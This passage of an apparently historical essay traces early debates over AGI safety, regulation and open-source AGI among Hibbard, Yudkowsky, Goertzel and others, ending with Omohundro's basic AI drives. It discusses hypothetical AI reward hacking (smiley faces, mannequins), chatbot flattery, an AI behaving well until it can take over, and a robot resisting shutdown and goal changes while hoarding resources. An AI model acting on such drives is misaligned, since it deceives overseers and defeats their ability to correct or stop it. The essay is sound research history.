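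He also complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. A company could claim to follow the guidelines and interpret those words to suit itself.

Judging by Konwinski's figure for training costs, Hibbard was about right on the hardware. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to spread power by spreading knowledge, because Hibbard expected the ideas to spread anyway and power to still belong to whoever could afford the machines. In 2003 he proposed putting those owners under democratic control, though by 2008 he was also arguing for open-source AI.

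Yudkowsky replied for the Singularity Institute on 10 May. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. With enough computing power, he argued, people who did not understand intelligence might create it by brute force, but they could not make it friendly that way. A company that told such an AI to maximize profits would not end up ruling the world, because the AI would not do what the company meant.

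He therefore thought there was "nothing to fight over". Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that fairly represented humanity, and people without that knowledge would be "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He found it hard to believe that a person able to master the problem would use the answer for "something so small and mean".

That last step assumes that understanding how to direct an AI makes someone generous. It may not, and the person who understands it may work for someone who is not generous. The rest of the argument depends on how well owners can control what they build. If they have no control, it hardly matters which of them builds an AI first, but if they can make an AI obedient without making it good, Hibbard's fear is reasonable.

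Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was picturing a different kind of AI, a tool that improves at about the same rate for everyone, so that no project is ever decisively first. If an AI could not improve itself rapidly, Yudkowsky was willing to leave it to "ordinary politics". He also doubted that an official could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard replied the next day that officials already inspect nuclear power stations. He had never said that regulation would be easy, only that without it "unsafe AI is a sure thing".

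Goertzel traced the dispute to the speed of takeoff. He thought peer review and government oversight might work if AI arrived gradually, but his own guess was a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. Unlike Yudkowsky, Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He did not want regulation yet, because he thought no project was near real intelligence and rules would only get in the way of research.

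On 26 May Yudkowsky asked Hibbard for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said no one who had proposed regulating AI had ever met this challenge. Hibbard admitted that his case rested on the danger of unregulated AI, not on "any confidence that I have all the answers". But he did draft a regulation, based on his own idea that AIs should value human happiness.

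Hibbard had also tried to answer people who feared that rules would slow down honest projects and let a reckless one win. He argued that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, and that the US government could fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He had less of an answer for countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would build AGI first because they were richer.

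### Resistance on the lists

According to Hibbard, most members of SL4 wanted no regulation at all. He noticed their hostility to regulation when they discussed testimony to US Congressman Brad Sherman's committee. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) attributed much of this hostility to libertarianism. Many people who wanted to improve on human biology saw any rule about biotechnology or superintelligence as an attack on their rights. He pointed out that hardly anyone extends this principle to artillery or nuclear weapons.

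Some of the resistance came more from a low opinion of voters than from concern for liberty. Samantha Atkins, who agreed with Yudkowsky about this, wrote on 21 May 2003 that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that "there is no divine right of democracy", and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. This reminded Hibbard of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while despising ordinary people.

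The critics had a point about competence, and Hibbard's own draft was an example, since Yudkowsky thought that enforcing it would kill everyone. But their only alternative was for the public to trust a few programmers. In 2004 Yudkowsky did propose that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster, which he called collective volition. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered this clearer than the old guidelines but thought it still didn't address the politics that would come before such an AI existed. Even the treaty Yudkowsky now wants would ban superintelligence rather than regulate its values.

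### Training an AI to value happiness

Hibbard had first published his own proposal in 2001. Engineers would build simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wire the result into more intelligent machines as their goal. This kept the AI's aims tied to those of living people, and he preferred it to a list of rules, which he thought would always be ambiguous. He wrote that a baby starts with simple feelings about warmth, milk and smiles, and develops from them a rich idea of what is good for its mother.

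Other list members saw a problem almost at once. On 14 May 2003, Durant Schoon, defending Yudkowsky's approach, warned that people might end up with tiny machines in their brains keeping them blissful. He wanted an AI that understood why its values were good. Hibbard replied that drugs do not make people happy in the long run, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. He added that an AI can judge one value good only by reference to another, so its builders would always have to supply some initial values.

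On 29 May Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could satisfy Hibbard's rule with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", all showing signs of happiness. Until the AI had the power to replace people with mannequins, it would have every reason to please real people. This was a more concrete version of the silent failure in the AIXI exchange. Hibbard found the idea ridiculous and replied that he liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

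The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated draft chapters for a book on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom was editing. In one, he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also retold a story about a US Army project to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky could not trace the story to a first-hand report and thought it might be a legend, but this type of error does occur.

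Hibbard objected on 5 June to Yudkowsky's use of his work. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize people at least as well as people do, so smiley faces would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered the next day that a galaxy-sized network given the same photographs would have made the same mistake. In his view, it was a mistake only compared with what the programmers intended, and they had not put that intention into the machine.

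In his reply to Yudkowsky on 7 June, Hibbard asked whether the supposed failure was one of intelligence or friendliness. He thought it made no sense for an AI to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a person from a drawing. He had also changed the design so that the AI would keep learning who was human and who was happy, with people's agreement as its reward, instead of having a fixed idea of happiness. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version, in which the AI averaged happiness over people so that it gained nothing by creating more of them, and counted the dead as extremely unhappy so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people.

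Yudkowsky gave his clearest answer on 12 June. In his example, an AI learns from fifteen pictures. Three are human smiles, labelled as good, and the other twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad. Later it is shown eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. It can easily tell the smiles from the smiley faces, but "human smiles are good" and "anything smile-shaped is good" both fit the original fifteen pictures perfectly.

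There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort eighteen new things into good and bad, and the fifteen labels do not logically rule out any of them. The AI's way of learning has to favour one, and intelligence alone does not make it favour the one its makers wanted. Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same weakness, and that an AI rewarded by people's agreement might fill space with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

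In his last long reply to Yudkowsky, on 15 June, Hibbard argued that people overwhelmingly agree about what counts as human, and that an AI rewarded for matching their judgements would learn to match them. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here, because an AI can know exactly what people would say and still act on some other standard if its training happened to instil one. But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had shown only that this failure was possible, and had no working alternative.

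Companies now train chatbots in a way that resembles Hibbard's design. One model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and another is rewarded for producing them. The method works well enough for commercial products, but the resulting chatbots tend to flatter users, because flattery earns approval even when it does users little good.

Hibbard later moved closer to his critics. In September 2012 he wrote a piece called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". That December his paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, soon to become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he became a research associate there. But in 2016 he wrote that he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

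### Whether anyone can prove that an AI is friendly

Yudkowsky hoped eventually to go beyond tests and prove mathematically that an AI would keep its goals as it rewrote itself. His model was chip design, where engineers use computer-checked proofs because they cannot repair 155 million transistors after the chip has been sold. Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he did not think anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and that making it "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

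In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) gave a mathematical reason for similar doubts. For any program that learns to predict sequences of numbers, someone can write a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts, and that sequence is barely more complicated than the program. A program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complicated too, so no short, elegant program can predict everything.

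Proving that a program is such a powerful predictor therefore also proves that it is very complicated. But Gödel's work implies that any fixed set of mathematical axioms can prove particular objects to be complicated only up to some limit. Very powerful predictors exist, but past a moderate level of power, mathematicians cannot prove that any given program is one. Legg thought this restricted what mathematics could establish about intelligent systems in general.

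Legg's theorem concerns how well a program predicts, not whether it is friendly. At about the same time, he sketched a separate argument that nobody could prove an AI friendly. The blogger Artir argued in a 2016 post, *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, that this argument fails, but shared Legg's doubts. A reader of the post suggested avoiding the difficulty by assuming that an AI is powerful and proving only that it would then be safe.

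A commenter on *Nonsentient Optimizers*, a post on Less Wrong, gave a more familiar example. A programmer may not know what move their chess program will make next, but can probably prove from the code that the move will be legal. So the limits Legg found do not rule out useful proofs about a program designed with proof in mind.

Deciding what to prove is harder, because "friendly" lacks the exact definition that "legal move" has. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the same institute as Hutter, had designed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change served its goal. If its goal were to produce smiles, it could prove that every change served that goal and still fill the galaxy with smiley faces. In October 2004 Yudkowsky complained that researchers overlooked this problem or treated it as a "casual afterthought", though he thought it unfair to single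 out Schmidhuber, who might never build the machine.

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had the impression that the Singularity Institute would trust only one centrally planned effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that relying entirely on one such effort would almost certainly fail. He suggested that the institute act more like an investment firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress.

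Several teams have a better chance than one of finding a design that works, but they also have more chances to make a fatal mistake. If each of five teams had an independent 10% chance of building an AI that nobody could control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41%.

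## OpenCog and the first case that open-source AGI is safer, 2007 to 2012

In early 2007 the Singularity Institute made Goertzel its director of research, although he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether anyone should build AGI before working out how to make it safe. The institute was best known for warning about AI, but for a time it helped pay for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI.

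The Singularity Institute told supporters about OpenCog in its *February 2008 Update*, an email newsletter. OpenCog was meant to be a common platform for AI researchers, with a shared store of knowledge and a scheduler to give different programs turns at working on it. Researchers could plug in a new learning method and see whether it worked better combined with other people's.

The code came from Goertzel's company, Novamente, which shared the initial cost with the institute. Goertzel ran the project with David Hart, and two programmers, Joel Pitt and Gustavo Gama, prepared the first release. They modeled the project partly on Linux. That summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related project, OpenBiomind. According to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the most successful students took on a piece small enough to finish in a summer.

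Goertzel wanted to begin with an AI equivalent to a toddler, in a robot or a virtual world, and then teach and study it. He had defended this plan against Yudkowsky on the AGI list. In the newsletter, the institute acknowledged "obvious risks" in publishing the code of an increasingly intelligent system. But it expected early versions to fall so far short of AGI that the project would not face the deeper ethical questions until later.

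That was reasonable for the first releases. But nobody can take back published code, so waiting is safe only if the developers recognize the dangerous stage before they reach it, and if the versions they have already published don't get a less careful group most of the way there.

The partnership faded after Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had backed it. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel, who had never directed any of the institute's other research, gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser. Someone from the institute later complained on Less Wrong that sponsoring software and appointing a director with a doctorate were supposed to make it more credible but hadn't. In February 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it was still laying the groundwork for its own Friendly AI project.

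### Hibbard's case for publishing the design

The newsletter also mentioned *Open Source AI*, a paper that Hibbard was about to give at the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008. Hibbard warned that a small group could use AI to become dictators. He expected that once machines did every job better than people, their owners would grow richer and most others would have no way to earn a living. The rich might also buy better brains, leaving everyone else unable to follow political debate, let alone take part in it.

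Hibbard's argument begins with the duties of experts. Modern societies leave many decisions to people who act on behalf of others, as elected officials do for voters and executives do for shareholders. The designers of superhuman AI, and those who control the money and machines for it, will make choices that affect everyone, so Hibbard concluded that they represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not". Neither the law nor public opinion recognized this, and he wanted both to change.

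Agents with so much to gain will be tempted to serve themselves instead of the people they represent. The usual protection is transparency, which lets those people see what their agents are doing. Hibbard thought that transparency in AI had to include an open-source design.

This step is weaker than it looks, because people who read an AI's code cannot remove the AI the way voters and shareholders can remove an agent who betrays them. The code also does not show which version a company is running, what the company has taught the AI, or what the AI is for. Government inspectors, like those Hibbard had proposed in 2003, could find out all of this without making the design public.

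He also argued that openness would help people find mistakes. He still doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly, but his reason was now that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. He thought the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws. Even if a proof existed, other people would have to check it for errors and confirm that the program met the proof's conditions.

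Open-source programmers call this Linus's law, after Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The law holds only if qualified people read the code. In March 2012 the developers of OpenSSL, an open-source program that much of the web used for encryption, released a version with a serious flaw, later named Heartbleed. Anyone could read the code, but nobody reported the flaw for two years.

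An AI that learns is even harder to check, because its code shows only how it learns. Much of what an OpenCog toddler believed and wanted would come from its teachers and experiences. Many readers of the code might well catch a programming error, but they would be less likely to catch the silent failure Yudkowsky had described, in which a selfish AI behaves well until it no longer needs to.

Hibbard's last reason was political. People would have to agree on new laws for AI, and he thought they would cooperate more readily if they, and experts they trusted, could see the design. He found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling because Yudkowsky wanted strict limits on how people designed AI but had contempt for politics, which left it unclear who would enforce the limits. Hibbard asked whether the institute planned to build an AI that took control of the world before governments could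 react. But he noted that its leadership was broadening, and gave Goertzel's appointment and OpenCog as examples.

Hibbard argued that openness brings out the best in people, citing his experience with Vis5D, a 3D visualization program he had made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true, and its users were surprisingly generous, whereas a closed program in his university department had produced a good deal of mistrust. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also weak evidence about misuse, because a program for displaying data is of very little use to a malicious person.

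### Why the answer to malicious builders needs a gradual takeoff

Hibbard recognized that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build a harmful AI. He answered that benign and competent people would outcompete them, and that the good AIs would then stop the harmful ones.

He expected the right side to win for two reasons. First, democracies lead in science and technology, so AI would probably appear in one of them first. Second, democratic governments control more technological resources than any other institution. If a broad public movement demanded AI that benefited everyone, he argued, governments would put those resources behind the open design and reach the Singularity first.

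In this argument, governments' lead over malicious builders comes from their greater resources, since both have the same design. This fits Hibbard's 2003 view that power would go to whoever could afford the largest machines. The argument also leaves people dependent on their own government and on their ability to vote it out.

The argument also depends on there being enough time for the public to notice the danger and organize, and for governments to respond and build something. Hibbard thought there would be, because people would get used to talking computers and household robots well before human-level AI, and this would start a serious political debate. He thought years or decades might then pass before superintelligence, because a new mind would have to learn by interacting with the world.

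If a malicious group's AI had a hard takeoff, the public movement would barely have begun, and no good AI would be strong enough to intervene. Even a gradual takeoff would not be enough for safety if the group could do irreversible damage with a modestly capable AI, for instance by designing a pathogen.

Hibbard was right that people would talk to machines long before superintelligence and start arguing about them politically. His reason for expecting a long second gap is more doubtful, because while every child has to learn everything from the beginning, developers can copy an AI once they have trained it.

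He also considered the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, and accepted that secrecy about them had arguably helped humanity. The elites who control those weapons have good reasons not to use them, because doing so destroys wealth and undermines their legitimacy. But an elite that used AI selfishly would become stronger, and could use it to stop anyone else from building their own. This is a good reason to fear a secret AI more than a secret bomb, but it does not make a published AI safer in the hands of someone who wants to kill people.

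### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In October 2010, after Goertzel blogged about his work on OpenCog, commenters influenced by the Singularity Institute told him that creating AGI without a proof of friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. One compared it to committing the Holocaust. He replied on 29 October with the post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, also carries.

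The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who made progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design was highly likely to cause the end of the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. What he rejected was "highly likely". He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from conversations and things he had read online:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
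2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff is very likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably friendly AI.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some feeling of connection with other minds. He doubted the second because human values seemed robust to him, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before an AGI had clearly matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He did not know how likely the fourth premise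 was, and thought researchers would have to find out by experimenting with early AGIs.

He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a real machine has to assume some theory of physics, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it changed itself, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

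Someone can reject the claim that catastrophe is "highly likely" and still think the danger is great. For example, they might think there is a 30% chance of a hard takeoff, and that an AI without a proof of safety would turn out badly in half of those cases. They would not believe the Scary Idea, but would still put the chance of catastrophe at 15%.

As an alternative, Goertzel still proposed building early AGIs and studying them to develop a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and prevent dangerous technology. But he also wrote in the same post that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If so, a pause is not a realistic option, and publishing the code would make one even harder to enforce.

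He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for mass destruction than about hard takeoffs. But misuse is the danger that open source most obviously increases. He wrote that people would have to think hard about it and protect against it as necessary, but he didn't describe how.

### Replies from Less Wrong and from Hanson

Some readers on Less Wrong thought Goertzel had misunderstood the idea that human values are fragile. In their view, the main worry was that programmers would underestimate how hard it was to give an AI those values and settle for a crude substitute, rather than that an AI would start with roughly human values and then lose them. Goertzel himself had called human values "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", which these readers saw as a reason for more care.

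Another reader compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in whatever its programmers have not tested. The reader expected bugs in how a self-improving AGI would behave once it was powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody could test that in advance. When someone suggested that the AI could fix its own bugs, the reader asked who would first fix the bugs in its ability to do so.

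A third reply concerned publication directly. The reader imagined an AI that designs a successor, checks that the successor has the same values, and then hands over control. More checking makes a mistake less likely but takes longer. If the creators publish the code, or someone steals it, several groups can run the same process, and the group that checks least is likely to get ahead. On this view, openness makes an accident more likely even if no group is malicious.

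Other readers agreed with Goertzel on at least one point. They said that if the institute had a complete argument, someone should have been able to answer him with a single link.

In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson was sceptical of both sides. He did not expect one unnoticed machine in a basement to take over the world within a month. If a machine could do that, he thought a provably friendly design would be unlikely to constrain it, and even less likely to come from a small, secretive team. But he expected machine intelligence to speed up the economy greatly and suddenly, and competition to produce creatures with values different from ours. In that sense, he considered a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely.

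Hanson's view challenges the hope that many AIs will keep one another safe. The AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over while competition gradually pushed all of them away from human values. Hanson was willing to accept this drift, since our values also differ from our ancestors'. He thought trying to create a world government to prevent it would be riskier.

### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

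Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Singularity Institute in September 2011 and soon became its executive director, debated Goertzel in writing from January to May 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it would transform the world and might destroy humanity, and that good results would take careful effort.

Goertzel described an argument he had already had with several people from the institute. When Anna Salamon spoke to a class he was teaching at Rutgers University in 2010, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Goertzel asked why, and by his account she answered that a random mind would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody planned to build a random mind, and that his own team wanted to build a roughly human-like one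 with friendly-looking goals and bring it up with care. She then made the much weaker claim that even a small risk was a reason for caution.

He asked the institute to abandon the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said publicly that the idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try to formalize the arguments himself and then write up whatever he still believed.

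Goertzel and Muehlhauser's main theoretical disagreement was about goals. Goertzel thought that turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse was a stupid goal, and that a very intelligent system was unlikely to have it. Muehlhauser asked by what standard it was stupid. He argued that an AI that already had this goal would judge any change to its goals by how many Mickey Mouses resulted, so it would have no reason to change them. Goertzel replied that a real AI could not consult its explicit goals about everything, because that would take too much computing, and that its other mental processes might gradually draw it away from such a goal.

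*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discussed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel asked why anyone should care what was possible in principle. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligence would remain devoted to calculating the digits of pi. A reader pointed out that some people already spend years on pi and even build supercomputers for it.

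Goertzel was right that possible combinations of intelligence and goals are not all equally likely. But if an intelligent system tends to drift away from the goals its makers give it, it may also drift away from friendly ones. His plan therefore depends on bad goals being less stable than good ones, and he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about Bostrom's version of the argument that many AIs would seek resources, whatever their final goals. Goertzel thought this would happen only if something like natural selection produced the AIs. Muehlhauser thought selection was unnecessary, since any system that makes plans has a reason to get whatever helps those plans succeed. Muehlhauser's argument is stronger, although a reason to seek resources does not establish how far an AI would go to get them.

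In his closing remarks, Goertzel said that both sides had stronger intuitions than arguments. The institute felt that AGI would kill everyone but could argue only that it might. He felt that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could argue only that this was plausible. In practice, therefore, they disagreed about what to do without a good argument either way. Goertzel observed that in a modern democracy people can often start a project on a rough intuition, but need either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria to stop someone else's.

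This is a fair description of how democracies work. But the usual freedom to try things makes most sense when the people who take a risk bear most of the harm, or when others can recover from a failure, and neither would be true of an AGI that killed everyone.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel had meanwhile written a fuller account of his own approach with Joel Pitt, one of OpenCog's original programmers. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, did not think anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI. They proposed nine ways to make one more likely:

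1. Design an AGI that can learn ethics as people do, from past cases, empathy, rules and habits.
2. Teach it ethics in stages, starting with practical matters such as sharing before abstract ideas such as justice.
3. Give it stable, explicit goals, with a few at the top that guide the rest.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, and involve people in them.
5. Connect it closely to the "global brain", meaning people, computers and the internet as a single system.
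6. Help people who disagree deeply to work out shared values for it.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another.
8. Develop the software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Build advanced AGI sooner, while progress is still slow.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to slow an AGI's self-improvement by giving it a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself. They noted that this was almost the opposite of keeping an AI in a sealed box. The more contact it had with others as it changed, the less likely it seemed to develop in an unexpected direction. But contact helps only if people understand the changes well enough to object, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more intelligent. Consultation also takes time, so a rival with a copy of the code has an incentive to remove the motivation to consult.

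In Goertzel and Pitt's plan, the AGI would learn from the global brain. It could be a character in an online game, where thousands of people could teach it at once. The AGI might give more weight to players who seemed to be respected, for instance because others often sought them out again. Its developers could also collect people's values from surveys, social media and Wikipedia, and use them to set its top goals. As a precedent, Goertzel and Pitt cited the New Zealand police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

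This would spread control over an AI's values as well as access to its code. It would also give influence to anyone who took part, including people who wanted to corrupt the AI. Twitter users did this in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from them. They taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Popularity is also a poor measure of moral judgement. Goertzel and Pitt knew that the internet often encouraged shallow arguments among people who already agreed, so they also wanted better tools for resolving disagreements.

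They thought starting sooner would be safer because computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same AGI ideas would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022 or 2032. Slower progress would leave time for ethical theory to keep up. If everyone waited, groups with little interest in ethics might later use powerful computers to rush ahead by brute force.

The argument works best if early work achieves progress that would otherwise come later in a sudden burst. But early work can also speed up later progress. Goertzel and Pitt expected more money to go into AGI once it could do exciting things, and an open project shares its discoveries with hasty developers as well as careful ones. OpenCog never tested the argument, because it never came close to human-level AGI, which its 2011 timeline projected for between 2019 and 2021.

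The proposed community of AGIs is an early version of the claim that many AIs would check one another. Goertzel and Pitt took the idea partly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They said the AGIs would need roughly equal power and similar ethics, and that it would help if the AGIs could read one another's minds. OpenCog's design included a way to translate thoughts between AGIs, but nobody had built it. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that the community would be no protection if one member had a hard takeoff while its ethics changed, though the others might be able to respond if the change was slow enough.

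### Open or closed, and why not a ban

Although they preferred open development, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that rigorously weighing its benefits against its risks "is impossible", because the answer depends on too many assumptions. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claimed to know what was best for everyone, even if those elites were "genuine saints". They also doubted that secrecy would work, because someone could take over a secret group's leadership, outsiders could seize the project by force, or a member could defect for money or power.

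However, they accepted that terrorists might fork an open AGI and make something terribly destructive. They took some comfort in how rarely terrorist groups used the dangerous knowledge already available to them. People who joined such groups generally could not turn published science into working technology. But a capable AGI might do that work for them, so the project's success could remove this protection.

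Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban on AGI was unlikely at any stage. Before an "AGI Sputnik" moment, when the public could see that human-level AGI was close, they expected that governments would not want to give up useful AI and would struggle to define what to ban. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on a definite test for progress towards AGI. Goertzel and Pitt also asked how an official would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing some permitted code with a better learning program.

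After a Sputnik moment, they expected some countries to keep developing AGI while others negotiated. Cheating would be hard to detect, since AGI research produces nothing as visible from abroad as a nuclear test. A failed ban could leave AGI to "rogue nations" with less interest in ethics. The one exception they allowed was a long technical delay after the Sputnik moment, which might leave time for a treaty.

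The argument that AGI development would be hard to detect is less convincing now. In 2012 it was natural to imagine AGI coming from a programmer with a good idea, but training a leading model now takes an enormous data center, which is harder to hide. Countries still have as strong an incentive to keep developing AGI as the 2012 argument claimed.

On a later web page about open AI, Goertzel still recommended *Nine Ways* and Hibbard's 2008 paper. His arguments from 2025 and 2026 rely more on networks that are hard to copy.

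### What a fork protects against

People on Less Wrong also argued about how open source would affect safety. One defender wrote that if an open-source project became unethical, its users could fork it and make an ethical version. This had just happened with the office software OpenOffice. Its developers feared that Oracle, which controlled it, would exploit its users, so they copied the code and continued separately as LibreOffice.

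A critic answered that a fork helps people who need good software for themselves but doesn't stop someone else from running software that harms them. If a company ruins a word processor, its users can switch to a fork. But if someone takes OpenCog, deletes the part that makes it consult people and tells it to make money regardless of the harm, the victims were never its users, so switching can't protect them. The objection applies to all nine of Goertzel and Pitt's methods, because whoever forks the code can leave them out. Goertzel and Pitt themselves imagined one team building a cautious AGI Nanny while another raced to launch the Singularity, each with its own fork of the same code.

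The defender replied that people with good AI of their own would be better at anticipating attacks and building defences. If the code were secret, they would face the same attacker without that AI. Publishing the code gives them a real advantage against a company or government that already has a powerful AI. But if the attacker needed the published code to get one, that advantage has to be weighed against having created the threat. The defence also has to work before the damage is done, so the argument again depends on the speed of takeoff and the offence–defence balance.

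### Yudkowsky's objection to re-creating Eurisko

Yudkowsky did not want even much simpler programs published. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that looked for new rules of thumb, including rules for improving its own search. It reportedly won a wargame championship and designed good circuits, but Lenat never released the code. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a Less Wrong member proposed writing an open-source version, partly because nobody had confirmed Lenat's results. The member had tried and failed to work out the program's main loop from the published papers.

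Yudkowsky replied that he was "glad the source code isn't published" and that a new version of Eurisko would be no service to humanity. He argued that a Friendly AI would have to change itself precisely, using an exact theory of its own intelligence, whereas Eurisko changed itself by trying things and keeping whatever worked. He did not think Eurisko itself had gone far enough to be dangerous, but he saw it as a first step on a path that would eventually lead to "shattered planets".

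One reader called this security by obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, and thought careful people should know as much as dangerous ones so they could build countermeasures. Another argued that humanity was stuck on one planet with dwindling resources and needed more intelligent software to survive, so frightening people away from AI was the greater danger. A third described the state of the field, citing a respected 2005 paper that had tested its learning method on a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares by five.

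Keeping Eurisko secret prevented anyone from checking whether it had done what Lenat reported, and the benefit was much less certain than this drawback. Yudkowsky thought that any self-modifying program even slightly better than earlier ones had a noticeable chance of ending in disaster, but he did not know how many improvements it would take to reach that point. His position would rule out publishing almost any progress of this kind until someone had a theory of Friendly AI. Goertzel and Pitt had the opposite problem, because they set no level of ability at which OpenCog's developers should stop publishing it.

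## What AGI researchers outside the labs did about safety, 2008 to 2020

Goertzel and his critics argued about OpenCog mostly in blog posts and comment threads. The yearly AGI conferences, which began in 2008, gave people a place to turn such arguments into technical papers. The meetings were small, and most AI researchers ignored them. Most of the papers had nothing to do with safety, but some were early and careful studies of several problems that safety researchers still work on.

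### Omohundro's basic AI drives

In *The basic AI drives*, a paper for the first AGI conference, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers took care to prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot whose only goal was to win games, and which chose the actions it predicted would lead to the most wins. Such a robot would have reason to protect itself and acquire money, even though nobody had told it to do either.

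The robot has a reason to study and improve its own program, because a better program would help in every later game. It also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. A system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where it started with less money. It can avoid this by giving every outcome a number for how good it is and choosing the action with the highest expected number. Economists call this assignment of numbers a utility function.

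The robot will then protect that function. If someone offers to make it care about poetry instead, it judges the offer by its present goal and refuses, because a robot that cared about poetry would win fewer games. Omohundro thought that almost all such systems would also protect the way they measure success, since a robot that mistook losses for wins would stop improving. The robot cannot win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers, energy and money would help it win, so it has a reason to collect them and use them efficiently.

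These tendencies don't require fear or ambition. Omohundro called them "drives" because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to counteract them. There are also exceptions, such as the example in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Few people would want to build that AI, but a designer could add a resource limit to a more useful goal. The limit would have to cover everything the AI might use, including other people's computers and the people themselves.

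The argument applies best to a system that plans consistently towards a goal, and less clearly to one that only answers questions. It also does not establish how an AI would act on these reasons. A chess robot that its owners can easily overpower does better by being useful to them than by stealing their computers, so it might behave well only until it grew stronger, as in Yudkowsky's example of silent failure.

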